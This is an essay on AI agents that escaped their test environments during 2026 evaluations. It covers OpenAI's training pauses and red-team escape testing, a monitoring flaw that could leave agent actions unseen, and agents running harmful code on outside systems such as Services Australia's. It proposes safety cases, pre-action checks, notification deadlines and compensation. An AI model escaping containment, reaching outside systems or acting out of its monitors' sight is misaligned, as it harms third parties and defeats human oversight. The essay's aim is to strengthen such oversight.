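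In August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September, despite new protections, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

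OpenAI tested the barriers better before ending the second pause than it had before ending the first. It had teams of agents try to escape from the repaired research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and that it then fixed the flaws. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while also hiding from its monitors. This is more reassuring about the monitoring than about the barriers. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations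 hadn't verified this.

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases the ideal form for this documentation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to the period before release by asking developers to explain why a system is safe enough to *develop*.

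A safety case for the ExploitGym tests might have rested on three claims: that agents couldn't reach outside systems, that staff would notice if they did, and that staff would then stop them in time. The events of 26 May refuted the first claim. On 27 June an alert led staff to a misbehaving run, which gave the second claim some support, but they let the run continue, which refuted the third. If this case had been written down, someone would have had to explain in June why the tests could go on. OpenAI's ordinary procedures did not require anyone to consider these events together.

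The case would also have to show that the safeguards don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has three barriers and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in about 0.14 of 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed. If every failure came from a shared service that opened all three at once, they would fail together in about 1,410 runs. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that the tests shared, so an argument that multiplied small probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk.

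OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, and the July incident happened in an evaluation. The broader process OpenAI described in November requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, but the reviewers are mostly insiders. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would each be able to veto a training run, and that those in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The vetoes are a safeguard against haste, although all the managers who hold them work for the company that wants the model.

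### What testers owe to outsiders

The original conditions require containment, monitoring and the ability to stop. These conditions need to be more specific for tests of capable agents, because a tester can believe all three are in place while its agents are inside someone else's network.

Testers should assume that outsiders are exposed, even when the environment is supposed to be sealed. Before the first run, someone should check from inside the environment that no connection is open, tell the agent truthfully where its permitted area ends, and give it an accepted way to report that a task can't be solved. The plan should also state who will contact any outsider who is harmed, and how. Testers therefore have to keep checking that containment (condition 4) holds.

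Condition 2 has to require monitoring while an agent acts. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and the staff who receive it are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process can take an hour. Anthropic's harmful code was available for about that long and ran on 15 systems. Actions that reach outside the test therefore need to be checked before the agent takes them. OpenAI already offers customers a second model that reviews risky steps in advance, and OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it examined.

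Requiring staff to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false is clearly better than the practice in June, when they needed a reason to stop. The pause should be automatic as far as possible, because people tend to stop believing alarms when more than twenty are false for every real one. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced 141 false alarms along with the six real ones. Pausing only the affected run for an hour after each false alarm would lose 141 hours of computing spread over many runs. Pausing the whole programme each time would stop it for almost six days, so a general halt should wait for confirmation or for several alarms at once.

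Testers should agree in advance to a deadline for notifying the owners of affected systems. Three days from the discovery of an intrusion seems feasible, since Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and wrote to the organisations on the Monday. The tester should send the message to a person on duty and follow up if nobody replies. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. Delaying publication can be right while a flaw is still unfixed, because criminals also read such reports, but the owner should still receive a private warning without delay. Other organisations testing the same model should receive a warning too.

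Independent review should come before a risky test as well as after it. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic and AISI both turned to METR afterwards. Such reviews are useful, but a review held after the harm can't prevent it. AISI's case also shows that public ownership is not enough. As a government body, AISI comes closer than any company to the democratic legitimacy that condition 11 requires, yet it approved its own live access and misjudged the risk. Someone outside the institute should have been able to object. The reviewer should also be able to check the repairs before testing resumes.

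Condition 16 covers compensation. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not help Hugging Face or Services Australia. An affected organisation has to investigate, replace passwords and perhaps rebuild its systems even if the intruder took nothing valuable. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight, and researchers lost access to the statistics portal. Testers should pay these costs without requiring the victim to prove negligence, and could buy insurance or set money aside before the test. Courts may eventually impose something similar. Australia's deputy prime minister thinks the Medicare incident raises the question of whether someone broke the law, but compensation shouldn't have to wait until that is settled.

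### Cost and delay

Meeting these duties takes money, computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it reports significant costs and delays to its research. In November it acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases. A small evaluation company might not be able to afford such a system.

Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for incidents and has notified over 100 organisations. Part of this cost arises because the agents were not monitored at the time. Smaller testers could reduce their costs by keeping most tests fully offline and sharing a secure facility for the few that cannot run offline.

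Delay also harms safety, because testers learn less about dangerous abilities that they are trying to find before criminals can use them. This is a good reason to pause the riskiest tests first and to restart safety work first, as OpenAI did when it gave that work priority in moving to secured environments. It is a weaker reason to run an uncontained test, which causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

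The harm so far has been limited, and Australia's government called the effect of the Medicare intrusion relatively minor. But some of the credit belongs to outsiders, which weakens the argument that the precautions are out of proportion. Hugging Face caught its intruder without help from OpenAI, and a maintainer who could have approved the malicious code decided not to. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and testers can't count on that vigilance from people who don't know a test is under way.

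Competition discourages voluntary restraint because a company that pauses and reports its incidents may fall behind competitors that do neither. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage. The Australian government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting law would help victims most if the deadline ran from the first credible sign of an intrusion. If it ran from the end of the company's investigation, it would have allowed most of the delay in the Medicare case.
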